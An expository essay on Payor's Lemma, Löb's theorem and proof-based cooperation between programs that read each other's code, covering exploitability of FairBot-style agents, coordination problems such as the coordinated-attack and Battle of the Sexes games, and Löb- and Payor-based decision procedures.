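The Payor-style rule describes the same behaviour as FairBot's, so its benefit lies in how players can reason about it. Ana can follow the betrayal argument from her own position, using only necessitation and distributivity. The March post suggests using GL once to establish that the definitions are equivalent, then settling each match in K4 with the Payor-style version. The post calls this an irresponsible generalisation from examples, but there is a reason it works in those examples.

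The Payor-style definition already contains the instance of Löb's principle that a match needs. Suppose that K4 proves P↔□(□P→Q) with the help of an axiom that introduces Ana's program. As shown above, P↔□Q follows, and so □P→□□Q. If □(□Q→Q) is true, K4 also gives □(□□Q→Q), and hence □(□P→Q). By Ana's rule P is true, and therefore □Q. So K4 now proves

□(□Q→Q)→□Q,

which is GL's special principle for the sentence Q. If a Payor-style FairBot exists for every possible opponent, K4 becomes GL.

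Such programs exist in PA, because Gödel's construction, which produced ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem, also produces sentences that satisfy Ana's rule. As in Payor's third construction, the self-reference is in the player, not the proof.

In weaker logics, the full definition may not describe a possible agent. If Ben defects in a model whose single world sees itself, Ana's rule becomes P↔(P→Q) with Q false. She should then cooperate exactly when she does not, so neither action fits. The "if" half of the rule, □(□P→Q)→P, avoids this problem because Ana can always satisfy it by cooperating. The proof of mutual cooperation uses only this half, so agents who reason in K can still use that proof. The "only if" half matters only against an opponent who may defect.

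## Can these agents be exploited?

Critch's theorem assumes only the "if" half of each neighbour's rule, so it also covers people who always pay, whom a defector can easily exploit. Yet *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* describes its result as unexploitable group cooperation. The theorem proves, using only the principles of K, that agents who follow the rules cooperate with each other. Calling this cooperation unexploitable also means that no such agent ever cooperates while another member of the group defects. The theorem does not address that claim, because it covers only groups in which everyone follows the rules.

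To test the second claim, we need both halves of the rule. Suppose that Ana pays exactly when her proof system proves that the group is reliable:

A↔□₁(□ₑE→E).

Ben follows the same rule with his own box, □₂, while Carla's program can be anything.

### An open defector

Let Carla be DefectBot, and let all three systems be PA, so every box is the same. PA can prove from Carla's code that she doesn't pay, so it proves ¬E. Ana's condition then simplifies as follows.

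1. Since E is provably false, □E→E is equivalent to ¬□E.
2. PA proves ¬E, so if it also proved E, it would be inconsistent. Conversely, an inconsistent PA proves everything, including E. So □E is equivalent to □⊥.
3. Ana therefore pays exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥, its own consistency.

By Gödel's second theorem, PA cannot prove this if it is consistent, so Ana keeps her money. Ben does the same.

Ana defects only because she cannot prove that the group is reliable in the sense of □E→E. The group is in fact reliable in this sense, because PA does not prove that everyone pays. Ana can see that Carla will not pay, but her rule doesn't tell her to defect for that reason.

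PA cannot prove that Ana defects either. It proves only A↔□⊥, so showing that she defects requires PA+1. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* reports the same fact about the two-player Payor-style FairBot, and describes it as surprising that the bot's defection against DefectBot depends on a consistency assumption. The assumption is needed because, in a Kripke frame, every boxed sentence is true at a world from which no other world is visible, so a Payor-style FairBot cooperates there even with DefectBot. Assuming that PA is consistent excludes such worlds.

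### From trust to belief to fact

Carla's program might defect for reasons that PA cannot settle. A general argument covers this case, provided that all three neighbours use the same sound formal system. Suppose that Ana pays.

1. By her rule, □(□E→E) is true, so the group has trust.
2. By GL's special principle, □E is true, so the group believes that everyone will pay.
3. Since the system is sound, E is true, and Ben and Carla pay too.

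Ana therefore never pays while someone else defects. But step 2 is Löb's theorem, which the lemma was supposed to make unnecessary, and K or K4 alone can't prove the result. In the model with a single world that sees itself, we can delete the boxes, so Ana's rule becomes A↔(E→E) and she pays even if Carla does not. Assuming soundness doesn't help, because □x→x is true for every x in this model. Critch's approach thus removes Löb's theorem from the proof that the group cooperates, but we still need the theorem to prove that no member can be exploited.

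As with FairBot, step 3 requires soundness, not just consistency. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla all use PA plus the false axiom □⊥, and Carla pays exactly when PA proves a contradiction, then Ana and Ben pay but Carla doesn't.

The argument is slightly different for the two-player rule P↔□(□P→Q). As the previous section showed, K4 derives P→□Q from this rule, so if Ana cooperates, Ben provably cooperates. Payor uses this in the comments on Critch's post to argue that nobody can exploit the agent. He also asks whether one should prove P→Q instead. PA cannot prove this in general, because when Ben is DefectBot, P→Q is equivalent to PA's consistency. The last step, from □Q to Q, must therefore be made by someone who trusts PA and reasons about it from outside.

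The same argument shows that the members of the fourth construction in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* can't be exploited if each pays *only* when their condition holds. If Ana pays, then □(□A→B∧C) is true. The iteration principle gives □A and then □□A, distributivity gives □(B∧C), and soundness gives B∧C.

K4 is enough for these arguments because the two-way rules already contain the instance of Löb's principle that the arguments need. In the single-world model, no agent can follow a two-way rule against a defector, but Ana can follow Critch's rule and lose her money.

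### When there is nothing to trust

A commenter on Critch's post pointed out that an agent could cooperate after proving that no argument for cooperation exists. If Ana could prove ¬□E, she could also prove □E→E, and her rule would make her pay. Another reader called this property self-destructive and asked why any agent would adopt it.

Payor replied that, because of Löb's theorem, an agent can never prove that E is unprovable, though it may be able to prove that E has no *short* proof. He suggested that the construction may work "just because two different weirdnesses are canceling each other out". The odd behaviour of conditionals would be dangerous only if the agent could prove that E is unprovable, and the odd limits of provability prevent that.

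His answer is correct for an agent reasoning about its own proof system. But Critch allows the three agents to use different extensions of PA, and a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one does not prove a particular sentence.

### Unequal proof systems

Suppose Ana reasons in PA+1, which is PA with the extra axiom ¬□⊥, and Ben reasons in PA. Carla is DefectBot again. She does not need a proof system to decide, but the joint box □ₑ has to include one for her, so suppose she has announced PA. The joint box covers what all three systems prove, which is what PA proves.

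Since E is provably false, □ₑE→E is again equivalent to ¬□⊥. PA does not prove this, so Ben defects. But Ana has it as an axiom, so she proves that the group is reliable, and she pays although neither of the others does.

Ana has made no logical error. If PA is sound, so is PA+1, and everything she has proved is true. Her rule makes her pay even though she can prove that Carla will not pay and that her own money is therefore wasted.

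This example uses only the "if" half of Ana's rule, so *any* program that satisfies Critch's condition for Ana must pay here. The example does not contradict his theorem, because Carla violates the third condition. But protection from exploitation matters only when someone breaks the rules, and Ana lacks it here. The claim that the agents are unexploitable is therefore false for the conditions as Critch states them. It becomes true if we add the "only if" halves and require all members to use the same sound system.

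The general argument fails at step 2. Löb's theorem needs the same box in both places, but Ana has □₁(□ₑE→E), where the outer box refers to a stronger system than the inner one. Against an open defector, a member pays exactly when their own system proves that the joint system is consistent.

A defector can exploit these agents by claiming to use a weaker system. Suppose Ana and Ben both reason in PA+1. If Carla also announces PA+1, the joint system is PA+1, which cannot prove its own consistency, so Ana and Ben are safe. If Carla announces PA instead, the joint system becomes PA, and she can exploit them both.

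The rule is easy to repair. Ana can require that all three systems prove the group's reliability:

A↔□ₑ(□ₑE→E).

Both boxes now refer to the joint system, so Löb's theorem applies and gives □ₑE. All three systems then prove that everyone pays, so everyone does pay if at least one of the systems is sound. The repaired rule still allows cooperation. If all three neighbours use it, the hypothesis of Payor's Lemma follows directly. Ana can also adopt it alone while the others keep Critch's rule, because Ben's and Carla's systems prove anything that all three systems prove.

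The following table compares four rules for Ana. The last column shows what she does in the example, where she reasons in PA+1, the others' systems are PA, and Carla openly defects.

| Ana pays exactly when | What her safety depends on | Does she pay here? |
|---|---|---|
| □₁(B∧C) | her system is sound | no |
| □₁(□₁A→B∧C) | the iteration principle, and her system is sound | no |
| □₁(□ₑE→E) | Löb's theorem, and all members use the same sound system | yes |
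| □ₑ(□ₑE→E) | Löb's theorem, and at least one system is sound | no |

In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski objects that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is very sensitive to the participants' proof strength. He thinks it should not matter much which of two systems an agent uses if the agent considers both very probably sound. With Critch's rule, differences in proof strength don't stop rule-following members from cooperating. But they can still determine whether a member is safe, and in this example the stronger reasoner loses.

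### Exploiting unconditional cooperators

Binmore, whom Barasz and colleagues quote, thought that a rational player should be able to exploit bad play as well as avoid losses. FairBot and the Payor-style FairBot are the same agent in PA, and both cooperate with CooperateBot even though they could safely defect. PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot, but it does so by testing how its opponent treats DefectBot. Several commenters on the March 2026 post found this choice of a third program arbitrary and looked for a test that involves only the two players.

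The post's author proposed a prudent variant that considers two hypothetical cases. In one there is a proof that Ana cooperates, and in the other there is a proof that she defects. She cooperates if she can prove that Ben would cooperate in the first case and defect in the second:

P↔□(□P→Q)∧□(□¬P→¬Q).

Another commenter proposed SharkBot, which has a weaker second condition. It only has to be *possible* that a proof of Ana's defection would lead Ben to defect:

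P↔□(□P→Q)∧◇(□¬P→¬Q).

Here ◇y again means ¬□¬y. SharkBot's second condition fails only if Ana can prove that Ben cooperates although she provably defects.

The two programs behave differently if they have limited time and the second search runs out. The prudent variant defects because it has not proved that Ben would retaliate, while SharkBot cooperates if it has already established the first condition, because it has not proved that Ben would tolerate defection. A third commenter preferred SharkBot, arguing that a weak reasoner using the prudent variant would often defect against a stronger one just because it failed to foresee the retaliation. The commenter compared unconditional cooperators to rocks and argued that a player should make sure an opponent is a rock before taking advantage of it. Payor agreed that a player should exploit an opponent only on the basis of a positive proof.

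### Why neither proposal works

The prudent variant's author later found a problem that "seems fatal". To cooperate with FairBot, the variant has to prove that FairBot would defect if there were a proof of the variant's defection. FairBot defects when it finds no proof that its opponent cooperates, and PA lacks such a proof only if it is consistent. In the Kripke frame, the variant therefore has to assume consistency at w1, where it simulates FairBot, and not just at w0, the real match.

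The prudent variant never cooperates with anyone, including its own copy. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove both that Ana cooperates and that she defects, so □⊥ implies both □P and □¬P. The variant's first condition therefore requires PA to prove □⊥→Q, and its second requires PA to prove □⊥→¬Q. PA would then also prove ¬□⊥, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

We might try to fix this by adding a consistency assumption to the second test, as PrudentBot does:

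□(¬□⊥→(□¬P→¬Q)).

The variant now cooperates with FairBot and with a copy of itself, but also with CooperateBot. PA proves that the variant cooperates with CooperateBot, so PA would be inconsistent if it also proved that the variant defects. The second test assumes that PA is consistent, which excludes the case it was meant to examine.

If we read the boxes as provability in PA, SharkBot defects against CooperateBot, but it doesn't reach mutual cooperation with FairBot or its own copy. Its proposer was "pretty sure" that it would cooperate with both and defect against CooperateBot. If PA were inconsistent, nothing would be possible in the sense of ◇, so any sentence that begins with ◇ implies that PA is consistent. A proof in PA that SharkBot cooperates would therefore prove PA's consistency, and no such proof exists.

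Without this proof, FairBot defects against SharkBot, but SharkBot cooperates with FairBot. SharkBot's first condition, □(□P→Q), holds because FairBot's code makes it cooperate with any agent that provably cooperates. Its second condition would fail only if PA proved the false statement that FairBot cooperates. SharkBot thus gets the worst payoff in the game against an opponent that would have cooperated if SharkBot had provably cooperated.

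When two SharkBots meet, both defect. The first condition would require a proof of □⊥→Q, since □⊥ implies □P. But the opponent is also a SharkBot, so Q implies ¬□⊥, and the proof would again establish PA's consistency.

The table below, worked out from these definitions, lists the row program's action first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | Own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
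| **Prudent variant** | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| **Prudent variant with consistency assumption** | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| **SharkBot** | D, C | D, D | C, D | D, D |

No other second condition would help, as long as the rule depends only on what is provable about the current match. Barasz and colleagues had already proved that a modal agent must consult a third program to both cooperate with FairBot and exploit CooperateBot. They also proved that letting a rule refer to the agent's own action does not produce a new kind of agent, so the theorem covers both proposals.

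A program that takes the *length* of proofs into account is not a modal agent, so the theorem does not apply to it. Payor sketches one in the same comments. It searches through longer and longer proofs for one showing how to get the opponent to cooperate. If it first finds a proof that cooperating would work, it searches for a limited time for a proof that defecting would work too, and cooperates if it finds none. The extra search keeps it from cooperating with a CooperateBot just because the proof that cooperating works was the easiest to find. Because the extra search is limited, an opponent can work out when it will end and check that the program will then cooperate. Payor warns that he hasn't properly vetted the idea and that it could easily break.

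## In what sense do the agents share a hope?

In the example with unequal proof systems, Ana paid for a bridge although she could prove that Carla would not. Her rule required only that she could prove □E→E, which she could. Critch reads □E→E as the claim that the group is trustworthy, but this is an odd description of a group in which one member openly defects. The formula can be read in at least two other ways, one of them as a hope.

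### Three readings

Critch's terms below come from his natural-language version of the proof, Demski's from *Comparing Payor & Löb*, and those in the last column from a commenter's reply to that post.

| Formula | Critch | Demski | The commenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| □x→x | trustworthiness | reliability | hope for x |
| □(□x→x) | verified trustworthiness | trust | coordination on that hope |
| □(□x→x)→x | the group cooperates if it verifies its trustworthiness | trust implies reality | the group enacts x if it coordinates on the hope for x |

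The logic is the same in every column, but the readings differ over why the conditional would be true. "Reliability" suits a weather forecaster. If she believes that it will rain, it rains, because her beliefs depend on the weather. "Hope" suits someone who can bring x about. If Ana believes that she will pay, she pays, because the belief leads her to do so.

### Endorsement and fatalism

The commenter considers an agent who enacts x because she believes that x will happen. She could have resisted x instead, so her response amounts to endorsing it, and that is sensible only if x is good. Suppose x is "all three neighbours give up on the bridge", and each neighbour gives up if they find a proof that all three will. Then ⊢ □x→x, and by Löb's theorem they all give up. Payor's Lemma gives the same result if each gives up after finding a proof of □x→x. The commenter calls this disposition "harmful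 fatalism", because the agents follow destiny when they could have chosen.

For a bad x, the commenter suggests that an agent might want the opposite disposition, □x→¬x, but warns that it only keeps x from being believed and doesn't prevent x itself. An example shows how complete the failure can be. The old bridge will collapse this winter unless Ana props it up, and she props it up exactly when PA proves that it will collapse. With x for "the bridge collapses", her rule gives

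x↔¬□x.

This condition defines Gödel's sentence G, which PA cannot prove if PA is consistent. Ana never finds the warning she is waiting for, and the bridge collapses.

The commenter also reads □x more loosely as "probably x" according to a prediction market. If a high price for "the bridge gets repaired" is enough to make the neighbours pay for the repair, their willingness to pay raises the price and makes it more accurate. The same mechanism applies to a disaster that people help cause because its price is high.

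A group needs one more step, because no member can choose alone what the group hopes for, and a newly formed group "doesn't necessarily know what it wants yet". On the commenter's account, its members therefore have to judge the hope before they act on it, by asking whether they would act on x if they found themselves hoping for it together. If they would, they have the lemma's hypothesis, □(□x→x)→x, and x follows by the lemma, even though nobody had evidence beforehand that the group was coordinated. The condition that they hope together still matters, because each member can carry out only one part of x. Ana may be willing to pay as part of a coordinated group but not unconditionally.

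The group doesn't need evidence of coordination, but it must prove the hypothesis. The commenter also holds that the details of a group's hope cannot have been written into any member in advance. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, however, puts the sentence E in every member's rule from the start, so the negotiation that the commenter describes would have to take place before Critch's theorem applies.

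### What the formula leaves out

If PA does not prove x, then □x→x is true whatever anyone wants, because its "if" part is false. If PA is sound, any sentence it proves about what the programs do is true, so □x→x is true in that case too. The formula therefore holds for every sentence about what the programs do, including E, ¬E and "Ana burns the bridge down". If the truth of □x→x amounted to hoping for x, the neighbours would hope for all of these at once.

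For example, in the group with an open defector, Carla has decided against the bridge and the others can see this in her code, but the group still counts as hoping for the bridge under the formula.

Requiring the group to *prove* □x→x does not help much. In GL, □(□x→x) is equivalent to □x, so programs that reason in PA would count as coordinating on a hope for every theorem, including 2+2=4. Agents whose beliefs satisfy KD45 believe □x→x for every x, so they would count as coordinating on both a hope for E and a hope for ¬E.

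The commenter's own wording partly answers this objection by describing hope as a value judgement that shows in an agent's policy and results from endorsing x. Ana's endorsement is her choice of a rule that makes her pay over one that makes her refuse. The formula □E→E may then be true *because* of such choices, but it is also true in cases where nobody has made them. The hope reading is therefore more convincing as an account of why somebody would adopt the rule than as a translation of the symbols. Demski's "reliability" fits the symbols better, because a forecaster who makes no forecasts is still reliable in the sense of never having made a false one.

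### An assurance contract for three donors

The commenter's comparison with an assurance contract is easiest to judge with numbers. Suppose the repair costs 300, each neighbour's share is 100, and the bridge is worth 150 to each of them. An organiser offers a contract under which nobody pays unless all three sign. These are Ana's gains and losses:

| Ana's choice | Ben and Carla both join in | At least one stays out |
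|---|---|---|
| Pay outright | 50 | −100 |
| Sign the contract | 50 | 0 |
| Do neither | 0 | 0 |

Paying outright is worthwhile only if the chance that both others join in is more than two in three. Signing is never worse than neither signing nor paying, whatever Ana believes about the others. In the analogy, signing corresponds to adopting Critch's rule.

But the contract doesn't have to refer to its own outcome, because the organiser counts signatures, which exist before anyone pays. Critch's rule does refer to the outcome, and it takes a theorem to show that the reference is harmless.

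Signing is also safer than adopting the rule. A signatory whose neighbour refuses keeps her money because the organiser never collects it. Ana has this protection only if her rule also specifies when not to pay and she has dealt with differences between the proof systems.

Many assurance contracts require only a certain number of signatures, not all of them, and the lemma covers these too. Let F be "at least two of the three pay", and suppose that Ana and Ben each pay if PA proves □F→F, while Carla never pays. If PA proves □F→F, Ana and Ben both pay, which makes F true. So ⊢ □(□F→F)→F, and the lemma gives ⊢ F. The bridge gets the two shares it needs, and Carla uses it without paying. If she had followed the same rule as Ana and Ben, all three would have paid, one more than the project needed.

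Neither device explains why anyone takes part. If Ben and Carla both refuse to sign, Ana gains nothing by signing, so nobody signing is a stable outcome. So is having three programs that never pay.

### The coordinated-attack problem

The usual account of how people coordinate relies on what they know about one another. In a standard test case, two generals are camped on separate hills above an enemy fortress. Neither army can win alone, but a simultaneous attack will succeed. In Hawke's version, from *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games*, the generals share all this information but cannot communicate and have not agreed on a time. They may win by luck, but they cannot guarantee victory.

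In another version the generals can send messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends word to attack at dawn. If the messenger arrives, the second general knows the plan, but the first doesn't know that the second knows it. A confirmation would settle that, but then the second general cannot tell whether it arrived. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge about knowledge, and no number of deliveries is enough.

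To see why, suppose the generals have a plan under which neither ever attacks alone, and that both attack after n messages have arrived. If the enemy had instead captured the last of these messengers and every later one, the sender of that last message would have noticed no difference and would still have attacked. Since neither attacks alone, the other general would have attacked too, although only n−1 messages had arrived. By repeating this argument, we find that both generals would attack even if no messages arrived. So if the plan rules out an attack when every messenger is lost, the generals can never attack under it.

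What the generals lack is *common knowledge*: both know the plan, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Write MK x for "every member of the group knows x" and CK x for "x is common knowledge". Van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and Kuznets, in *A New Hope*, state two principles that capture the endless list in finite form:

- CK x→MK(x∧CK x). If x is common knowledge, everyone knows x and knows that it is common knowledge.
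- If ⊢ y→MK(x∧y), then ⊢ y→CK x.

Together they make CK x equivalent to MK(x∧CK x). Common knowledge is thus a *fixed point*, a sentence equivalent to a condition that contains the sentence itself. The second principle explains how people can gain common knowledge. Suppose Ana reads out her rule while all three neighbours are in the same room. Let x be "this is Ana's rule" and y be "she reads it out in front of everybody". Whenever y is true, everyone knows both x and y, so Ana's rule becomes common knowledge after a single event. A messenger's arrival doesn't create common knowledge in this way, because only one general sees it.

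### Code in place of messages

Programs that read one another's code can obtain something similar from one proof. Take □ₑx, the statement that all three neighbours' systems prove x. A proof is a finite object that PA can check, so the iteration principle holds for the joint box, and distributivity then gives

□ₑx→□ₑ(x∧□ₑx).

This has the form y→MK(x∧y), with "all three systems prove" in place of "everyone knows" and □ₑx as y. So when all three systems prove that everyone pays, they also prove that they all prove it, and so on through every level. The generals would need another messenger for each level.

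The solution works only if the code reaches its readers. Suppose each program travels by a messenger who may not arrive, and a program that has received nothing keeps its owner's money. Ana then can't prove what Ben will do, because she can't prove that her code has reached him, so the generals' problem arises again. Critch's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that PA proves all three rules.

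Readable code also lets players make binding commitments, which messages alone do not. Hawke remarks that without such commitments, communication would plausibly not produce cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A program cannot depart from its own code, so an opponent who reads the code learns what the program is bound to do.

Even perfectly legible programs need a common target to cooperate, as the disagreement over Dan showed. If one general's program attacks at dawn only after finding a proof that the pair is reliable about attacking at dawn, and the other's does the same for dusk, neither army attacks.

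### Goals that need no discussion

Hawke uses the term *tacit game* for a situation in which allies cannot communicate reliably, and his logic determines which goals two players can guarantee in such a game. He assumes that both players adopt the joint goal as their own, that each takes an action that guarantees the goal if such an action exists, and that neither takes an action that guarantees failure. These assumptions and the structure of the game are common knowledge.

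Call an action *solidary* if at least one choice by the other player would make it succeed. The pair can guarantee a goal without talking if they could do so by talking, and if one of them has an action that succeeds against every solidary action of the other. Let each general choose between dawn and dusk:

| Goal | Choices that achieve it | Can they guarantee it without talking? |
|---|---|---|
| At least one attacks at dawn | all except dusk and dusk | yes |
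| Both attack at dawn | dawn and dawn | yes |
| Both attack at the same time | dawn and dawn, or dusk and dusk | no |

Either general alone can secure the goal in the top row by choosing dawn. For a joint attack at dawn, choosing dusk would guarantee failure, so each can rely on the other to avoid it. Hawke models ruling out dusk as a public announcement, but nobody has to make one because both generals draw the same inference from their common knowledge. For the goal in the last row, dawn and dusk are both solidary, and neither general has an action that succeeds whichever time the other chooses.

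The last two rows show that the generals can guarantee that both attack at dawn, but not that both attack at the same time, even though the first goal implies the second. Once they accept a second good outcome, they can no longer predict each other. Being able to guarantee each of two goals also doesn't mean they can guarantee both together. They can guarantee "if the first attacks at dawn, so does the second", and the same with the roles exchanged, but not the two combined, since that again means attacking at the same time.

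If the bridge needed only Ana and Ben, only one combination of choices would achieve "both pay", so in Hawke's logic they can guarantee it. This result assumes the shared hope. Each treats the bridge as a personal goal, so the money Ana would lose by paying alone does not affect her decision. The result therefore does not solve the stag hunt. Critch's theorem requires less goodwill, since the neighbours may agree to pay only if they can verify the group's reliability, but it requires far more transparency. It also holds for any number of members, whereas Hawke treats two players and gives a counterexample to the obvious extension to three.

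### Another operator called hope

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues use "hope" differently, to mean a weaker substitute for knowledge. They study distributed systems, networks of computers that work on a common task, in which some agents may be *byzantine*. A byzantine agent can depart from its instructions in any way, and may also have false perceptions and memories without realising it. No agent can rule out that it is byzantine, so agents can know very little in the strict sense, not even that they are working correctly.

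"Ana hopes that x", written hope(x), means that if Ana is working correctly, she knows that her working correctly implies x. She doesn't have to want x. For example, if a reliable sensor reports that the bridge has collapsed, a correctly working Ana may "hope" that it has. A faulty agent hopes for everything, including the contradiction ⊥, so the logic defines "Ana is faulty" as hope(⊥).

Designers can use the operator to reason about how far to rely on reports. Suppose at most one of the three neighbours is faulty, and all three hope that the bridge is down. Then at least two are correct, and if a correct agent hopes x, x is true, so the bridge is down. *Common hope* means that everyone hopes x, everyone hopes that everyone hopes x, and so on without end. It obeys the same two principles as common knowledge, with "hopes" in place of "knows".

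The distributed-systems hope is a box, while the commenter's hope is the conditional □x→x. If we read the box in that conditional as the distributed-systems operator, it becomes hope(x)→x, which is true for every x exactly when the agent is correct. This is much closer to Demski's reliability than to desire.

The operator obeys necessitation and distributivity, so Payor's Lemma holds for it, but the lemma tells us nothing there. It is a principle of the logic that agents always hope they are correct, and if they are correct, hope(x)→x is true. Distributivity therefore gives

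hope(hope(x)→x)

for every x. Trust is automatic, as it is in KD45. The same goes for common hope, which has the same logical properties as individual hope.

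## Can agents use the lemma to choose what to aim for?

Critch's theorem applies only after someone has chosen the outcome E that appears in every member's rule. This choice is easy when a bridge is the only thing at stake. But an agent facing an unfamiliar problem may know only which actions it can take and which outcomes it prefers, and it needs a decision theory to choose an action from that information. In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski describes a procedure for doing this based on Löb's theorem and tries to construct a counterpart based on Payor's Lemma.

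### Searching for good consequences

In the Löb-based procedure, the agent considers each action a and searches for the best outcome x for which it can prove a→x. It then takes the action with the best provable outcome. Demski concedes that this is a "weird and spooky way" to describe choosing actions for their good consequences.

Löb's theorem matters when the consequences of an action depend on what others can prove about it. Suppose the bridge needs only Ana and Ben to pay. Ana gains nothing by not paying, so she pays if she can prove A→B, and Ben pays if he can prove B→A. A proof that both pay would yield both conditionals, so Löb's theorem applies as it does to two FairBots, and both pay. Ana found the goal "both pay" by looking for what follows from paying, rather than starting with it.

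### How a valid proof can mislead

A simpler problem shows a weakness of this method. Ana can take one of two envelopes, one containing 5 coins and the other 10. PA proves "if she takes ten, she gets 10" and "if she takes five, she gets 5", so the procedure selects ten.

If ties go to ten, PA can also prove that Ana takes ten. It then proves "if she takes five, she gets 10", because the "if" part is false. This theorem is harmless, since it only produces a tie. If ties go to five, a proof of the same sentence would make her take five and get 5. PA would then prove both that she gets 10 and that she gets 5, so if PA is consistent, no such proof exists and she still takes ten.

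This protection depends on searching for the *best* consequence of every action. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) shows that an agent that acts on any valid argument for an action does not have it. UDT is updateless decision theory, and cousin_it is the forum name of Vladimir Slepnev, who originated FairBot. In his example, a separate search program gives the agent proofs. The agent takes an action if it receives a valid proof that the action gives a certain payoff and that any alternative gives at most as much.

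Suppose Ana is this agent, and her program searches only for a proof of sentence M: "If Ana takes five, she gets 5, and if she does not, she gets at most 5."

1. If PA proves M, the search program finds the proof and Ana takes five.
2. She then gets 5, so the first half of M is true. The second half is true because its "if" part is false.
3. PA can follow this reasoning, so ⊢ □M→M. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ M.

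Ana therefore receives a valid proof of M, takes five and loses 5 coins. M is true, but she wrongly treats a conditional about an action she does not take as information about what that action would have brought her.

The search program in this example is malicious. Vladimir Nesov remarks in the comments that it differs from a normal one only because it skips the natural proofs. But cousin_it warns that a designer could produce the same failure by accident. If the contents of the second envelope depend on a long calculation, the natural argument for taking ten gets longer, while the misleading argument for five doesn't need to include the calculation. A search that starts with actions likely to have short proofs may then find the misleading argument first. The forum post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* also argues that this failure becomes more likely as the agent's world gets more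 complicated.

### A Payor-based counterpart

Payor's Lemma uses trust in a good outcome instead of belief in it. Demski tries to turn this idea into a search by following the same steps as for Löb's theorem. The formulas below show these steps, where a means "the agent takes this action".

| Step | Löb | Payor |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | if ⊢ □x→x, then ⊢ x | if ⊢ □(□x→x)→x, then ⊢ x |
| Condition for believing x | □(□x→x) | □(□(□x→x)→x) |
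| What to make provably true for a good x | □x→x | □(□x→x)→x |
| The "if" part of that conditional | □x | □(□x→x) |
| The same, with the outcome made conditional on the action | □(a→x) | □(□(a→x)→(a→x)) |
| What to search for a proof of | a→x | □(a→x)→(a→x) |

A Payor-based agent thus looks for the best x for which it can prove that a→x is *reliable*, and takes the corresponding action. In PA, this search gives the same results as searching for a proof of a→x itself, including the misleading ones, because by Löb's theorem PA proves that a→x is reliable exactly when it proves a→x. Demski notes that the Payor-based and Löb-based procedures appear closely related in provability logic, and thinks this might be a good sign, because the Löb-based one works well for agents that search for proofs.

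The equivalence depends on making both occurrences of x conditional on the action. If we use a→(□x→x) instead, the Payor-based search can give badly wrong results. For example, if the agent takes action a exactly when PA is consistent, then PA proves a→(□⊥→⊥), so the search would count a contradiction among the consequences of a.

Demski is not sure that this is the right analogy, and does not think it generalises Critch's strategy. We can test this by letting Ana and Ben both use the last row of the Payor column, with "both pay" as x. Ana then pays if

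□(□(A→B)→(A→B)),

and Ben pays if the same formula holds with A and B exchanged. K4 proves that both pay:

1. Suppose Ana does not pay at some world. Then at some world v visible from it, □(A→B) is true, but Ana pays and Ben does not.
2. Since Ben does not pay at v, some world u visible from v has Ben paying and Ana not paying.
3. Since Ana does not pay at u, some world visible from u has Ana paying and Ben not paying. Arrows are transitive in K4, so this world is also visible from v, which contradicts □(A→B) at v.

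The rules in the Löb column do less well in K4. One model has two worlds, each visible from both. Only Ana pays at the first, and only Ben pays at the second. The rules "pay if □(A→B)" and "pay if □(B→A)" are true at both worlds, although Ana and Ben never both pay. The Payor-based rules exclude this model, but not the version without the arrow from each world to itself. Critch's rules exclude both versions because they need only K. The analogy therefore keeps only some of the lemma's advantage.

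Critch's agents all check the same sentence about the whole group, while Ana and Ben each check a conditional that starts from their own action. To choose a common sentence, Ana would have to know who the other members are and what counts as doing their part. Demski doesn't see how to generalise Critch's strategy without giving the agent this data, which he says "seems anti-naturalistic". An agent that is part of the world it reasons about should be able to work out from a description of that world which things in it are other agents.

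The Payor-based search also needs a notion of belief for which trust is not automatic. If an agent with KD45 beliefs searched its actions this way, every action would seem to lead to the best outcome the agent could describe.

### Two good outcomes that conflict

Even agents who know all the players may have more than one good outcome to choose from. Suppose Ana and Ben can build a new bridge at a northern or a southern site, and the work takes two people. Ana lives in the north and Ben in the south. Their payoffs, with Ana's first, are:

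| | Ben goes north | Ben goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Ana goes north | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Ana goes south | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Game theorists call this game the Battle of the Sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Both players going to the same site is a Nash equilibrium, whichever site it is.

Let N be "both go north" and S be "both go south". If Ana's and Ben's programs satisfied the lemma's hypothesis for both sentences, PA would prove both N and S. But PA also proves that nobody goes to both sites, so PA would be inconsistent. The programs therefore cannot apply the rule "do it if we trust ourselves to do it" to both outcomes. They need an order of priority, such as "go north if PA proves □N→N, otherwise try south". If both programs try north first, the lemma applies to N and both go north.

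Agents that use PA for every check can fail to coordinate on a second outcome. Suppose Ben refuses to go north, and Ana would accept south if north fails. If she uses PA for both checks, a proof of S would have to show that her first check failed. This would show that PA leaves something unproved and is therefore consistent, which PA cannot prove, so both would stay at home. They can avoid this by using PA for the first outcome on the list and PA+1 for the second. PA+1 proves that Ana's first check fails, and if Ben also uses PA+1 to check S, they both go south. The programs therefore have to agree on which proof system to use for each outcome.

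They also have to agree on the order. Suppose Ana tries north first and Ben tries south first, each using PA for the first check and PA+1 for the second.

1. For PA to prove N, it would have to prove that Ben's check for south fails, and therefore that PA is consistent. So Ana's first check fails, and Ben's first check fails for the same reason.
2. PA+1 can prove that Ben's first check fails. Since that check is the only one that could send him south, PA+1 proves that S is false, and Ana's second check fails too. Ben's second check fails in the same way.

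Both stay at home and get 0, although each was willing to accept the other's favourite site.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) discusses the general problem that players in bargaining may each follow their part of an efficient equilibrium, but not the same one. It examines whether programs that can read each other's code could reduce the resulting losses. It builds on Oesterheld and Conitzer's idea of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how the players play that leaves nobody worse off, however they would have played without it.

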